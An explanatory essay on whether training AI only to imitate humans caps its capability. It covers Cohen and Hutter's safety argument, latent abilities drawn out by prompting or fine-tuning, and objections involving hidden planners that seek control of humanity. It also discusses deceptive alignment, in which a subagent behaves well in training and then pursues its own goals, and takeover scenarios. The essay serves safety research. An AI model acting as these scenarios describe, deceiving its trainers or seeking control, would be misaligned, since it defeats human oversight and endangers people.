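# Training AI only to imitate humans: whether it caps capability, and the objection that greater ability lies hidden inside

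## What an imitator is and what a cap on its ability would mean

Imitation learning trains an AI system on examples of behaviour. People do something, a computer records it, and developers adjust a program until it does much the same in the same circumstances. Engineers use the method for robots and vehicles. Imitating human writing is also the first stage in making a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

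Some AI safety researchers propose training advanced AI only to imitate people, because a good imitation of a human does nothing that a human could not do. Critics object that predicting people accurately can require abilities people lack, and that other prompts, further training or unfamiliar inputs may bring those abilities out. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, hoping to show regulators and developers which kinds of algorithm are dangerous. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) set out the core of the objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*.

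### Learning from a record of behaviour

The demonstrator is the person or people whose behaviour the system should reproduce. The training record pairs each situation with what the demonstrator did in it. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of a human driving a robot among people. Nobody needs to write a rule for how much room to leave a pedestrian, because the driver's choices already imply one.

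Cohen and Hutter describe the training as follows. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The computer gives the network a recorded situation, and the network returns a probability for each possible action. The computer then adjusts the parameters to make the action the human took slightly more probable, and repeats this with the next recorded situation. After enough repetitions, the network is a predictor, meaning that it can take a situation that is not in the record and return probabilities for what a human would do there.

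With text, the situation is the passage so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) reports that the vocabulary usually holds between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, and that the network gives each one a probability at every step. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. A language model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model.

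### The penalty for surprise

The computer needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was. The usual choice is log loss. If the predictor gave probability q to what actually came next, then

log loss = −log q

With natural logarithms, the penalty for a probability q is 0 when q is 1, 0.69 when q is 0.5, and 4.6 when q is 0.01, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. The penalty for a passage is the sum of the penalties for its tokens.

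A small example shows what this penalty rewards. Suppose that in a certain chess position a club player captures a pawn 70% of the time and retreats a knight the other 30%. The predictor gives the capture probability q and the retreat 1 − q. Its average penalty is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

| Predicted probability of the capture | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.632 |
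| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.80 | 0.639 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

L is lowest when q equals the true probability, 0.7. Its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is negative below q = 0.7, zero at 0.7 and positive above it, and the same calculation works for any other true probability. Overconfidence reduces the loss on the seven captures by less than it increases the loss on the three retreats.

Not every penalty behaves this way. If the penalty were 1 minus the probability given to the event that occurred, its average would be 0.7 − 0.4q. That is lowest when q is 1, so the predictor would learn to give the capture a probability of 1. Statisticians call a penalty strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimise its average. Aboulalaâ notes that log loss is, up to rescaling, the only strictly proper penalty that depends solely on the probability given to the event that occurred.

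Even the best predictor in the example pays 0.611 on average, because the position does not settle what the player will do. Anything above that floor is the KL divergence from the player's probabilities p to the predictor's probabilities q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

For a predictor that assigns a probability of 90%, the KL divergence is 0.154. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.116, so the order matters. Minimising log loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator, and roboticists often state the goal in that form, as in *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026). The formula doesn't limit how much ability it takes to find the true probabilities, and the objection rests on this.

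### From predictor to imitator

To turn a list of probabilities into behaviour, the computer draws one option at random according to the list. Aboulalaâ pictures a dart thrown blindly at a line of length 1, cut into pieces whose lengths are the probabilities. The piece it hits is the next token. The computer adds that token to the passage, computes new probabilities and draws again. The result is a sample, and a predictor used in this way is an imitator. In the chess position, it captures seven times in ten and retreats three times in ten, as the player does.

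If the retreat is the stronger move, the imitator finds it exactly as often as the club player does. If the imitator always took the most probable move, it would never find the retreat and would play this position worse than the player. In positions where the player usually chooses well and sometimes slips, the same rule would remove the slips. So the rule for choosing among predictions changes ability a little, even without retraining. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the standard view of the limits: even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and where imitation has beaten humans, the gain has typically come from carrying out human actions faster and more reliably.

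Developers usually sharpen a chatbot's raw probabilities or cut off the unlikely tail before sampling from them. One reason, given by Aboulalaâ, is that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token passage will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes a related weakness, in which errors build up because a model always continues real text during training but continues its own text in use. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system meets in use and those it learned from.

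A base model also has an enormous number of demonstrators. The text it is given to continue determines which of them it imitates, and choosing that text is called conditioning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt as picking out the possible worlds in which that text exists, so that the model predicts what would come next in those worlds. For example, a prompt that opens like a physics paper makes a physicist the likely author. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds that the resulting persona need not be benevolent.

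### What comes after the prediction stage

Developers seldom release a base model. They usually fine-tune it first, training it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Fine-tuning on answers written by people is still imitation, but of a narrower group. Reinforcement learning is different because the model produces its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely, whether or not any human would have made them.

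McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, contrasts two chess programs. One learns from a database of grandmaster games and returns the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other explores its own games and returns the move most likely to win. Both output one move at a time and may look alike from the outside, but only the first has human play as its target.

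In language models the two kinds of training meet in one formula. Developers commonly reward good outputs and subtract a charge, of strength β, for straying from the base model, measured by KL divergence. The ideal solution, as Aboulalaâ gives it, is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

A reward can make a system regularly choose the best moves that its demonstrator rarely plays. In the club player example, if the knight retreat earns a reward of 1 and the capture earns 0, the probability of the retreat rises from 30% to 76% with β at 0.5, and to 98% with β at 0.2. With β at 0.1, a move that the player finds only once in a hundred tries would be chosen more than 99% of the time.

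Today's leading models are not pure imitators, because they have all also been trained with reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents with a penalty for departing from a purely predictive base model. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often its answers were right, according to OpenAI measurements cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper explains that later training can weaken this match.

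One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay concluded that the question of what a model trained purely on human text could do had become purely theoretical by 2024. That is a fair description of commercial products, but the proposal is about what developers should build. A rule against the later training stages would be worth its drawbacks only if the prediction stage were safe without them.

### Above the author, above the best human, above humanity

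"Human level" can mean several things, and arguments about a cap often slide between them.

An imitator is above its author when it does better than the particular person whose behaviour it is continuing. A small improvement is enough, so a copy of the club player that never tires and makes fewer slips is above its author, even with no ideas beyond the player's own.

To surpass the best human, a system must do some task better than anyone alive. Bengio and colleagues doubt that imitation rules this out, because developers train language models on almost all sources of written text rather than on one person, and such a system could plan with a breadth of knowledge that no individual has. A system that equals the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law surpasses every individual in breadth, but it may not beat the specialist on any problem within either field. Its advantage would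 appear on problems that need both fields at once.

An AI is above humanity if it can reach results that people could not reach however many of them worked together. The sources differ on whether running many copies of an AI counts toward this level. Bengio and colleagues stress that millions of copies could exchange information far faster than people can by speech or writing, so copying alone might carry an imitator past human capabilities. Hubinger and colleagues judge the level task by task, and hold that simulating many slightly superhuman minds for long periods does not move a system into a higher class. The difference matters in practice because a limit on each copy's ability does not limit what the copies do in total. Ten thousand imitators of a competent engineer, each working at fifty times human speed, would have no skill that the engineer lacks, but they might still outproduce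 any firm in the world.

We can infer little about one of these levels from evidence about another. The safety argument depends on whether the system can do things that people, acting together, could not defend against. Outperforming the average author in the training data is a low standard, and the argument does not depend on whether a model meets it.

### Ordinary outputs and everything a system can be made to do

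A capability cap is an upper limit on what a system can do, here the level of the humans it imitates. The cap may apply to ordinary outputs, meaning that samples from the system stay within human range when it is used as intended. Or it may apply to everything anyone could get the system to do. The proposal is much stronger if this wider cap holds, and the objection is mostly to the wider cap.

The chess imitator's sampled moves are at club strength, so its ordinary outputs are capped, but the network may be capable of stronger play. Someone could put a grandmaster's name at the top of the game record, sample a hundred moves and keep the one a chess engine rates highest, or fine-tune the network on a few dozen master games. These methods are called elicitation. If one of them produces master play, the network had a latent capability, an ability that its ordinary outputs did not show. Distribution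 shift might also reveal a latent capability without anyone trying to elicit it.

Log loss cannot rule this out, because it measures only the probabilities the network outputs, not how the network computes them. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a study by researchers at Anthropic of how the company's model, Claude, predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents positions in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space and makes comparisons by rotating the helix, a method that would be hard to guess from the training task. Hubinger and colleagues list nine candidates for what a capable language model might be doing internally, from applying a loose collection of heuristics to running a predictive model of the world.

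Even the narrower limit is only on how often a model produces certain text. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so a base model could in principle write any text, including a proof that no human has found, though the chance may be so small that it would never happen in ordinary sampling. Selection among samples and reinforcement learning both change those odds, and how much they can change them depends on how small the odds were to begin with.

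It is also unclear where elicitation stops and building a new system starts. With enough games and reward, developers could turn almost any network into a strong chess player, even one that began with random parameters, so the result would not be evidence of anything about the imitator. An ability was "latent" only if the change needed to bring it out was modest compared with the ability itself. There is no agreed threshold, so it helps to compare that change with the effort of training the same ability from scratch.

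## The case for training systems only to imitate humans

Michael Cohen, who co-wrote *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, had proposed the idea six years earlier in a short post, *Just Imitate Humans?* (Cohen, 2019). He asked whether copies of ordinary people, running on computers, could be enough to get the world safely past the arrival of advanced AI. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* had already listed imitation in 2018 as one way to build a safe agent, since a close enough copy of well-meaning behaviour should also be well-meaning.

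### A household at a keyboard

Cohen's demonstrator is a group of people living in a house with a computer, which presents images, videos and audio files and lets them respond at the keyboard. Cohen wants "happy humans who earnestly try to follow instructions". Their keystrokes are the actions, and everything that happens between keystrokes is an observation. The system has to learn the household's policy, meaning the probability of each action after any history of actions and observations.

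In the idealised version, with unlimited computing power, the system starts from a large set of candidate policies that includes the true one. Each candidate has a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates it:

P(policy | record) ∝ P(policy) × P(record | policy)

Once the record is long enough, the developers take the single most probable policy and freeze it. In terms of log loss, this is the candidate with the smallest value of

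−log P(policy) + total log loss on the record

If simpler policies have higher priors, the first term penalizes complexity. Several later arguments about imitators are about which kind of program scores best under this formula.

A frozen policy takes little computation to run, because the computer no longer has to track the other candidates. It also stays the same after testing, unlike a system that keeps learning. Cohen hoped that many fast copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, though he recognized that someone would still have to persuade every serious laboratory to stick to imitation.

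One commenter on the post pointed out that a safe imitation would have to model human values accurately, whereas a reinforcement learner could be dangerous with only a rough idea of them. Cohen thought that moderate errors would do little harm, because an imitator would have to be extremely wrong about people to be wholly indifferent to human life. He argued that operators could also offer incentives, as employers do, and that if the tasks were doable and everyone was fairly content, only something very unlike a human would organise a rebellion. He added that an imitator that accurately represented how its values differed from a person's would have to contain an accurate model of the person, and that this model alone would be simpler and fit the record better.

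Another commenter's worry, that people themselves are not safe in extreme circumstances, is harder to answer. A faithful copy of the household would behave as its members would under pressures none of them has faced, such as running as thousands of high-speed copies to police the world's AI laboratories. One response is to let the imitator consult its demonstrator when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a formal guarantee for this approach.

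*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* argues that imitation needs demonstrations from experts, whereas non-experts can often judge a result. It adds that much of an expert's skill lies in thinking, which may be hard to recover from actions alone. For these practical reasons, the paper treats imitators as an intermediate step, perhaps as research assistants that help with other safety work.

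### Copying the reasoning as well as the behaviour

In 2023 the London company Conjecture proposed building AI systems that copy human thinking directly, so that they would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded the company the year before to work on the control of advanced AI. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* sets out a plan for systems whose limits developers can predict, and postpones the harder problem of giving an AI the right goals.

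An emulation of a club chess player would go through the same steps as the player, such as noticing a threat, considering a few replies and looking two moves ahead. If the emulation does nothing beyond those steps, a cleverer prompt can't bring out a stronger player, as it might in an ordinary imitator. The proposal therefore aims to limit any hidden ability as well as the ability the system normally shows.

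Conjecture was willing to implement a step of reasoning with a neural network or conventional code, without copying the brain, provided that the step did what the human step does and nothing else went on in the background. The company used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how. Developers usually gain new abilities by adding more Magic, and they discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only long after its release. Conjecture wanted to use as little Magic as possible and keep a record of where it remained. Even a perfect scan of a human brain would fall short of that standard, because the result would still be a black box even if we trusted the scanning process.

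Under the proposal's test, emulations should be able to replace some of the people in any organisation or procedure without drastically changing its behaviour. Conjecture wants emulations to pass this test because laws, contracts and management all assume participants with roughly human abilities, and societies have long experience of keeping such participants in check. One reader replied that corporations, including AI safety companies, are hardly evidence that we know how to do this.

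Conjecture acknowledged that its route would be slower. It compared the choice to the one between Deep Blue, a chess computer that took a great deal of specialised human work, and AlphaZero, a simpler program that learned by itself and became far stronger. It also said in a footnote that emulation doesn't solve misuse, and that a malicious or negligent user could still cause disaster. Conjecture withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build general systems. Without those details, readers had trouble judging the plan. They asked for one concrete experiment and a reason to expect anyone to choose the slower method. One called the plan a list of desirable properties rather than a research agenda.

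*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes an interview in which Leahy described how he would use such a system. He said he would produce enormous economic value with it and trade with everybody, asking in return that they not build artificial general intelligence. He assumed that the system would stay secure and that nobody would steal it, so his plan relied on guarding the system as well as on the limits of its abilities.

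The programme changed considerably over the next three years. In February 2024, Conjecture's *2 Years* announced that the company was "all in" on emulation after many months of dead ends, and described breaking cognitive tasks into primitive building blocks using fine-tuning and synthetic data. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* describes training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly as components of a larger system. That reduces the amount of Magic in any one place, but each component is still a network that nobody fully understands. By December 2024, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) was presenting the work as "cognitive software", and Conjecture was publishing guides to making small games with Tactics, its tool for building AI applications. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture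 was winding down, and he joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

The company's closure is weak evidence against the idea, because companies close for many reasons. But the most ambitious attempt to build a system whose ability is capped by design ended without a public demonstration that such a system can be capable enough to be useful.

### No human has ever taken over the world

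Cohen returned to the subject with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind in a paper published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. Their defence concerns what the network is trained to do, so it doesn't require anyone to understand what goes on inside the network.

No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore imitate humans badly in both respects, and would be easy to tell apart from a human. An advanced imitator is likely to imitate well, so it very likely won't do this. Cohen and Hutter add that the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects otherwise, since the training is aimed entirely at making the system indistinguishable from people. Better training makes an imitator behave more like a person, whereas it gives an agent trained to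 be as competent as possible more power to reach its goals.

The first premise, that nobody has taken over the world, may be true because nobody wanted to or because nobody could. Many rulers have taken all the power they could get, so inability must be a large part of the explanation. If a hidden ability gave an imitator a real chance of taking control, its training data would contain no example of what a person does with such a chance. The argument would then depend more on the second premise, that hardly anyone would choose human extinction. That premise is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a takeover in which everyone survives under a tyrant.

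How strongly training discourages a catastrophe also depends on what actions the catastrophe would require. Suppose that at every decision, an imitator gives a one-in-a-million probability to something no human would do. Its log loss rises by only about 0.000001 per decision, which no developer would notice, yet over a million decisions it has a 63% chance of doing such a thing at least once. One such action would not be enough to take over the world, however. If a takeover needed a hundred in a row, and each was an independent accident, the probability would be one in 10⁶⁰⁰. The danger is serious only if some process inside the network coordinates the actions, which is why nearly all the arguments against Cohen and Hutter involve a hidden planner.

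The paper claims less than its title might suggest. Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitators "would likely not cause human extinction", and that the risk from them is small. They don't argue that imitators contain no superhuman ability, and several of their replies would hold even if imitators did. Hubinger and colleagues come closer to asserting a cap. They see no reason to believe that pure imitation would generalise beyond the ability of the people imitated, and count this as a drawback of the method, but they don't show that imitators can't contain greater ability.

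The claim also does not cover an imitator combined with whatever people attach to it. Bengio and colleagues point out that computers can search through possibilities at a scale no human can match, as the Go program AlphaGo did, and that AI systems can write such tools themselves. An imitator that wrote a search program would still be behaving as a human might, since human programmers can write them too, but the imitator and its program together could do things no human can.

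The policy conclusion has the same limits. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term, without delaying that effort by applying the same rules to imitators. Today's leading language models would not qualify for the lighter treatment because they undergo reinforcement learning after their imitation training. In a separate paper on that practice, Cohen and colleagues showed that penalising such an agent for straying from a purely predictive base model can fail to keep its behaviour acceptable.

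### A planner inside the predictor

Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper replies to six arguments that an imitator would be dangerous. They restate each argument in their own words because the originals are often brief or scattered. Their replies address the worry that a hidden ability might act by itself. The objection to imitation also includes the worry that a user might elicit such an ability on purpose or that something might bring it out by accident. A reply may answer one of these worries well without addressing the other.

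In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that even a predictor might need goals. Very good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to and which thoughts to pursue. Some part of the network would make those decisions, with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity and its resources, so this part would try to get it. Cohen and Hutter call such a part a subagent.

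They answer that a subagent needs some model of its actions' consequences to choose between them, and they compare two such models. In the simpler one, Model N, an action changes the calculation now running, and nothing after that calculation ends matters. In Model M, an action changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world. Both fit everything the subagent has encountered, because engineers build computers so that a running calculation has no effect outside the machine until it produces its output. Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, favours Model N, and a subagent that uses Model N, however clever, makes no plans for the outside world.

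One objection is that Model M adds no complexity, because the network already needs a detailed picture of Earth to predict people, and that picture includes the computer. Cohen and Hutter reply that this picture covers only what actually happens, while a subagent comparing actions must also work out what would follow from the ones it doesn't take. Model M therefore needs an extra rule that alters the state of one computer to match each action under consideration, which makes it more complex. They make a similar argument about hardware faults. A strange enough calculation might disturb the world outside the machine, but a subagent that had never observed such an effect would have no reason to try for it.

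This is a good answer to the worry about spontaneous action, partly because it works at any level of ability. It doesn't address deliberate release, because it concerns the subagent's aims, not what a user could do with the subagent. The reply also depends on how the network was trained. When the training data are a fixed record, the network's outputs don't affect what it receives next. If a developer later trains the same network by reinforcement learning on conversations or software tasks, its outputs do affect what it receives next. Model N then no longer fits, and the developer could have removed the protection without meaning to.

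### Plans that nothing carries out

Yudkowsky made a related point in 2023, writing that if you can simulate a human doing mathematics or planning, "somewhere inside you is the ability to do math and means-end reasoning." Means-end reasoning is working out which actions would achieve a goal. He took the point further in an essay on prediction the same year. In the version that Cohen and Hutter answer, the planning routine finds that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and then does so.

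One objection is that a predictor of humans needs to simulate only human planning, which is a bit lazy and mostly good enough. Nobody has shown that simulating a different kind of planning, one that would use every available resource, helps to predict anything people do.

The other objection is that making a plan is different from carrying it out. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money in a bank account. The routine returns a sequence of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something actually sends the emails and makes the payments. The routine directly changes only the values in the memory of the machine it runs on. A routine whose task was to choose those values for their effects on the world would be dangerous,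 but a predictor has no use for one, because it needs to work out what a person at a keyboard would plan.

This reply is convincing about spontaneous action but offers almost no protection against release. Under it, a planner may exist, and safety depends on nobody connecting that planner to anything. Users and developers connect language models to email, code and payment systems because they want plans carried out. The remaining protection comes from the first objection, that the planner is only as good as a human one, which Cohen and Hutter support mainly by asking for evidence to the contrary.

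Cohen and Hutter come closest to addressing deliberate misuse when they discuss a 2022 short story by the writer Gwern Branwen. They draw from it the argument that an imitator of human text might treat its own recent outputs as the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continue the story to its usual end. They think this is unlikely by default, but accept that a user could arrange it, as with ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment that gave a language model the goal of destroying humanity. They reply that the imitator would write what a human author would write, and that human authors can't write a plan that would conquer the real world, even if they can describe a machine conquering a fictional one. This addresses the concern about using prompts to release hidden ability, as long as the outputs stay at the level of human authors, but not the concern about fine-tuning or selection among many samples,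 which change what the system writes.

### Whether optimal planning is the simpler explanation

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2019 that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would". A learner biased toward simple explanations might therefore become an optimal planner and pursue some goal by superhuman means.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit the whole record of human actions, and people don't always act optimally. A model that was human-like in most contexts and optimal in a few would be more complicated than one that was human-like in all of them. Developers couldn't restrict the record to optimal actions, because people can't reliably recognise them.

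The formula for choosing a policy shows how quickly evidence can outweigh simplicity. Suppose the optimal planner starts with a prior a million times higher than the human-like policy's, but each recorded action is ten times more probable under the human-like policy. After six actions the two policies are equally probable, and after nine the human-like policy is a thousand times more probable. In the discussion of his 2019 post, Cohen argued that planners intent on taking over the world would lose probability even faster, because the recorded humans don't act that way.

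Krueger called this "a very good argument" but was unsure how decisive it was. His concern was that a neural network, unlike an ideal Bayesian learner, doesn't weigh all the candidates at once. It might learn to plan in general before it learns the human limits on planning, and it could be dangerous in between. Cohen and Hutter reply that if a better explanation is only a small change away, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make the change. That suggests the dangerous period would end, but it doesn't show that the period would be harmless.

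This is the strongest reply to the objection about release, because it gives a reason to doubt that the network contains a superhuman planner at all. But a network could predict the club player's moves by finding the strongest move and then estimating whether this player would see it. Its predictions would match the record, mistakes included, and fine-tuning could still bring out the stronger chess player inside it.

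In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert well-timed errors to gain influence over our world. He considers this possible but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world out of some range of worlds, and that a hypothesis that draws directly from the same range, without the beings, is simpler and explains the data equally well. This answers a worry about corrupted predictions but has little bearing on what abilities users could draw out of the system.

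### An imitator that only behaves well in training

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system behaves well during training in order to pursue another goal afterwards. This could happen in an imitator if it contained a subagent with its own goal and an accurate model of its situation. That model would include the facts that the subagent runs on a computer on Earth, that poor predictions lead training to change its parameters, and that its outputs will affect the world after deployment. The subagent would therefore predict people well until training ended. Nobody could tell this network from an honest imitator by its outputs during training.

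Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper takes its examples from reinforcement learning and claims only that deception might occur. Hubinger maintains that the argument applies to any kind of machine learning. In their first reply, which extends the one about Model N, Cohen and Hutter argue that a subagent arises in an imitator only if it helps with the current prediction. To help, it doesn't need to model a world that continues after the next parameter update, or to identify itself with a particular program on a particular machine. So even if a subagent is intelligent, it takes a further assumption to conclude that it has an accurate picture of its situation.

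Their second reply is that training would gradually remove the subagent, because it keeps adjusting every parameter to reduce the log loss. A deceptive network must contain a part that works out what a human would do, which Cohen and Hutter call the subimitator. During training the subagent only passes on the subimitator's answer. A fixed "yes" would do that job equally well, and the subagent's parameters would be more useful for spotting exceptions. The subagent can't prevent the change, because its only real choice is whether to pass on the answer, and it can't control adjustments to a great many parameters through that one choice.

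The argument gives the direction of the change but not its speed. Training on the record adjusts a parameter only to the extent that the parameter affects the output, so a routine with no effect would erode only through other pressures, such as the common practice of shrinking all parameters slightly at each step. The reply addresses the concern about release only for abilities that are idle during training. If a network uses its knowledge of chemistry to predict what chemists write, training will strengthen that knowledge, and a user can then try to elicit it.

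Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this second reply is not conclusive, because it depends on the model's architecture, and nobody knows exactly what future architectures will be. If a network runs its results through the same parameters repeatedly, or shares parameters between its parts, the subagent and the subimitator may overlap, and training that preserves one may preserve the other. They still expect erosion in that case. For example, a network that learned to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording would gradually lose the second skill if its training continued on pictures alone. But the overlap problem already applies to some extent to transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they use the same parameters at every position in a passage. The first reply, that predicting the next action gives a subagent no reason to model anything beyond that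 action, is stronger for such systems.

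## A proof for an imitator that asks for help, and its limits

Cohen and Hutter's argument suggests that a dangerous imitator is unlikely, but it doesn't quantify the risk. Four years earlier, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on how often an imitator causes events that its demonstrator would hardly ever cause. Their imitator keeps learning while it works and asks the demonstrator for help when plausible models of the demonstrator make different predictions.

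### How small errors grow

An ordinary imitator learns from situations its demonstrator reached, but it has to act in situations it reaches itself. In a racing game, a good player stays near the middle of the track, so recordings of their play contain few examples of recovering from the edge. If the imitator makes a bad turn and ends up at the edge, it is more likely to make another error. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that this compounding can make the total error grow with the square of the task's length.

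Suppose that in the situations the demonstrator reaches, the imitator errs with an average probability of ε per step. If the task lasts T steps and no step can cost more than 1, then

imitator's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + T²ε

With an average error rate of ε = 0.001 over T = 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 10, compared with 0.1 if errors had no effect on later steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that some tasks reach this bound. Suppose the imitator has a 10% chance of error at the first step and no errors afterwards, which still averages 0.001 per step. If it can't recover from that first error, it loses all 100 steps one time in ten, for an average loss of 10. If the errors are instead spread evenly across the steps and the imitator can't recover from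 any of them, the average loss is about 4.9.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The imitator drives, the demonstrator labels each situation with what she would have done, and the developers retrain on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the imitator's extra penalty is roughly uTε, where u is the largest penalty one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, that is 0.1 in the example. But if one wrong action can wreck the car, u may be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again.

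The quadratic growth depends partly on how developers train the imitator. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that with log loss the extra error grows only in proportion to T, even if the imitator never asks the demonstrator anything. For their result to hold, the demonstrator must follow one fixed rule without randomness, and the candidate models must include that rule. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is worse than the classical bound suggests, and longer demonstrations don't help.

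Nearly all of this theory assumes that the task restarts. Cohen and colleagues compare this to giving a driving program a new car after every crash. They contrast it with a sales representative writing to real clients, because nobody can restart a relationship with a client or simulate one accurately enough to practise on. An imitator whose mistakes could be catastrophic also can't start over, so they wanted a guarantee for a single run without restarts.

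### An imitator that acts on the lowest estimate

The 2021 algorithm keeps many models of the demonstrator and never stops learning, whereas Cohen's 2019 proposal selected one model and froze it. Each model starts with a prior weight and assigns a probability to every action after any history of actions and observations. The collection of models may be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. It could contain every computer program that outputs such probabilities, with the prior weight halving for each extra bit of program length.

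At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight and forms a top set. A model gets in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives, and takes the action with that probability.
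4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

In symbols,

probability that the imitator takes action a by itself = min π(a), over all models π in the top set

θ = 1 − the sum of these minimums

Here is one step for an imitator of the club chess player, with α set at 0.1.

| Model | Weight | Weight needed | Capture | Retreat |
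|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.085 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.097 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Model D is not in the top set. The imitator captures with probability 0.60, retreats with probability 0.20, and asks the player with probability 0.20. If model A is the true one, the player's answers bring the total probabilities to 0.74 for the capture and 0.26 for the retreat, close to the player's own 0.70 and 0.30. Lowering α to 0.01 would admit model D and raise the chance of asking to 0.75. A smaller α therefore gives more protection but takes more of the demonstrator's time.

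While the true model is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator is to take it. If we include the times it asks for help, the probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's.

The same rule restrains a deceptive model that matches the demonstrator for 5,000 steps and then predicts a harmful action. At step 5,001 the true model gives that action almost no probability, so the minimum probability is almost zero and the imitator very probably asks the demonstrator. The demonstrator's answer then reduces the deceptive model's weight, without anyone having to look inside the models or work out which one is deceptive.

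### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tried the algorithm on an invented travel agency with three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the demonstrator sends a colleague four yes-or-no answers, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each answer to be "yes" with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three clients and four answers each, there are twelve unknown probabilities and therefore 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the demonstrator. A client leaves once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the set that client wants.

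With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator ran for 32,768 steps, and a client needed a restaurant in about three steps out of eight. Over 20 runs, it asked the demonstrator for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. It handled about 96% of the requests alone.

Midway through a run, at step 1,000, the probabilities that models in the top set gave to one particular answer for the second client ranged from 0.11 to 0.44. The imitator cautiously used the lowest, 0.11. The example shows that the method can work when the true model is on a short list, but it doesn't test what happens when the list leaves the true model out.

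### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the true model and A the number of possible actions. The theorem on limited querying is

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A(24/w + 12)/α³

The right-hand side is finite, so the chance of asking must shrink as the run goes on, though the questions need not stop. If θ were 1/√n at step n, the sum of the cubes would be about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. By then it would be asking at about one step in a thousand.

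This bound is extremely loose. If the 531,441 models of the travel agency's demonstrator start with equal weights, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the actual sum can't have been much more than 487, the number of questions.

Another theorem concerns the true model's place in the top set:

probability that the true model is in the top set at every step ≥ 1 − α/w

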